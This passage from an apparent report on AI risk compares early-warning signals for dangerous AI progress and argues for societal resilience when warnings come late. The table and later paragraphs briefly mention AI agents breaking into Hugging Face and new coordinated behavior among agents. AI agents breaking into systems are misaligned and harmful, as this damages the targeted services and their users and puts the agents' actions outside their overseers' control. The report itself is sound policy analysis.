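| Faster growth on a measured scale | Time horizon, capability index | At least 4 months after the change, and 16 or more in Epoch's test | Anyone, once the models are public | Nothing automatic, except possibly under a company's AI research threshold |
| New ability in an unreleased model | Internal test scores | Days before use | Company staff | Safeguards, if the framework covers the ability |
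| New behavior among many agents | Messages between agents | Up to 2 months before the Hugging Face break-in | Company staff, if they look | An investigation afterward |
| Faster research inside a company | Internal measurements | Possibly months before disclosure | Staff and embedded evaluators | Whatever the company decides |

In three of the four cases, the first evidence would appear inside the company. More sensitive public benchmarks would mainly help with the first case. To detect the others, outsiders would need access to internal models and logs, and somebody would need the authority to act on what they found.

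### Resilience when warnings fail

If warnings are likely to be late, one alternative is to make society better able to withstand surprises. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and argue that it "must become central". They expect AI to improve quickly but think organizations, laws and habits will largely determine how fast it changes society. They also expect powerful models to remain widely available, so restricting or aligning individual models cannot be the only protection.

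Resilience doesn't require anyone to predict the date or exact cause of a disaster. A hospital with tested backups can recover from an attack by AI agents, a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee. Kapoor and colleagues still want warnings, and they plan regular tests in which agents attempt long, open-ended projects, including AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. If reviewers began accepting such papers, that could be an earlier sign of automated research than another high score on a programming test.

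The main objection is that some harms may leave no time to adapt. If AI that improves itself arrives soon, Mowshowitz expects it to go very badly and probably kill everyone, which would leave no institution to learn from the mistake. Less extreme dangers could also move faster than institutions. While a regulator spent a year writing and enforcing a new rule, the time horizon would grow about sevenfold if it doubled every 4.3 months, and 64-fold if it doubled every two months.

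Slow adoption of AI delays harms that depend on organizations changing how they work, such as job losses. It gives less protection against hacking or a dangerous new pathogen. Companies have been slow to reorganize around AI, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not have to wait for them to do so.

The objection applies most strongly to plans to adapt after a shift has begun. Backups, spare hospital capacity and secure software help even without warning if they are already in place, though not against a catastrophe that nobody survives. Preparation may be falling further behind. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warned in *Load-Bearing* (December 2026) that AI is becoming essential to US critical infrastructure faster than the country can protect against the risks.
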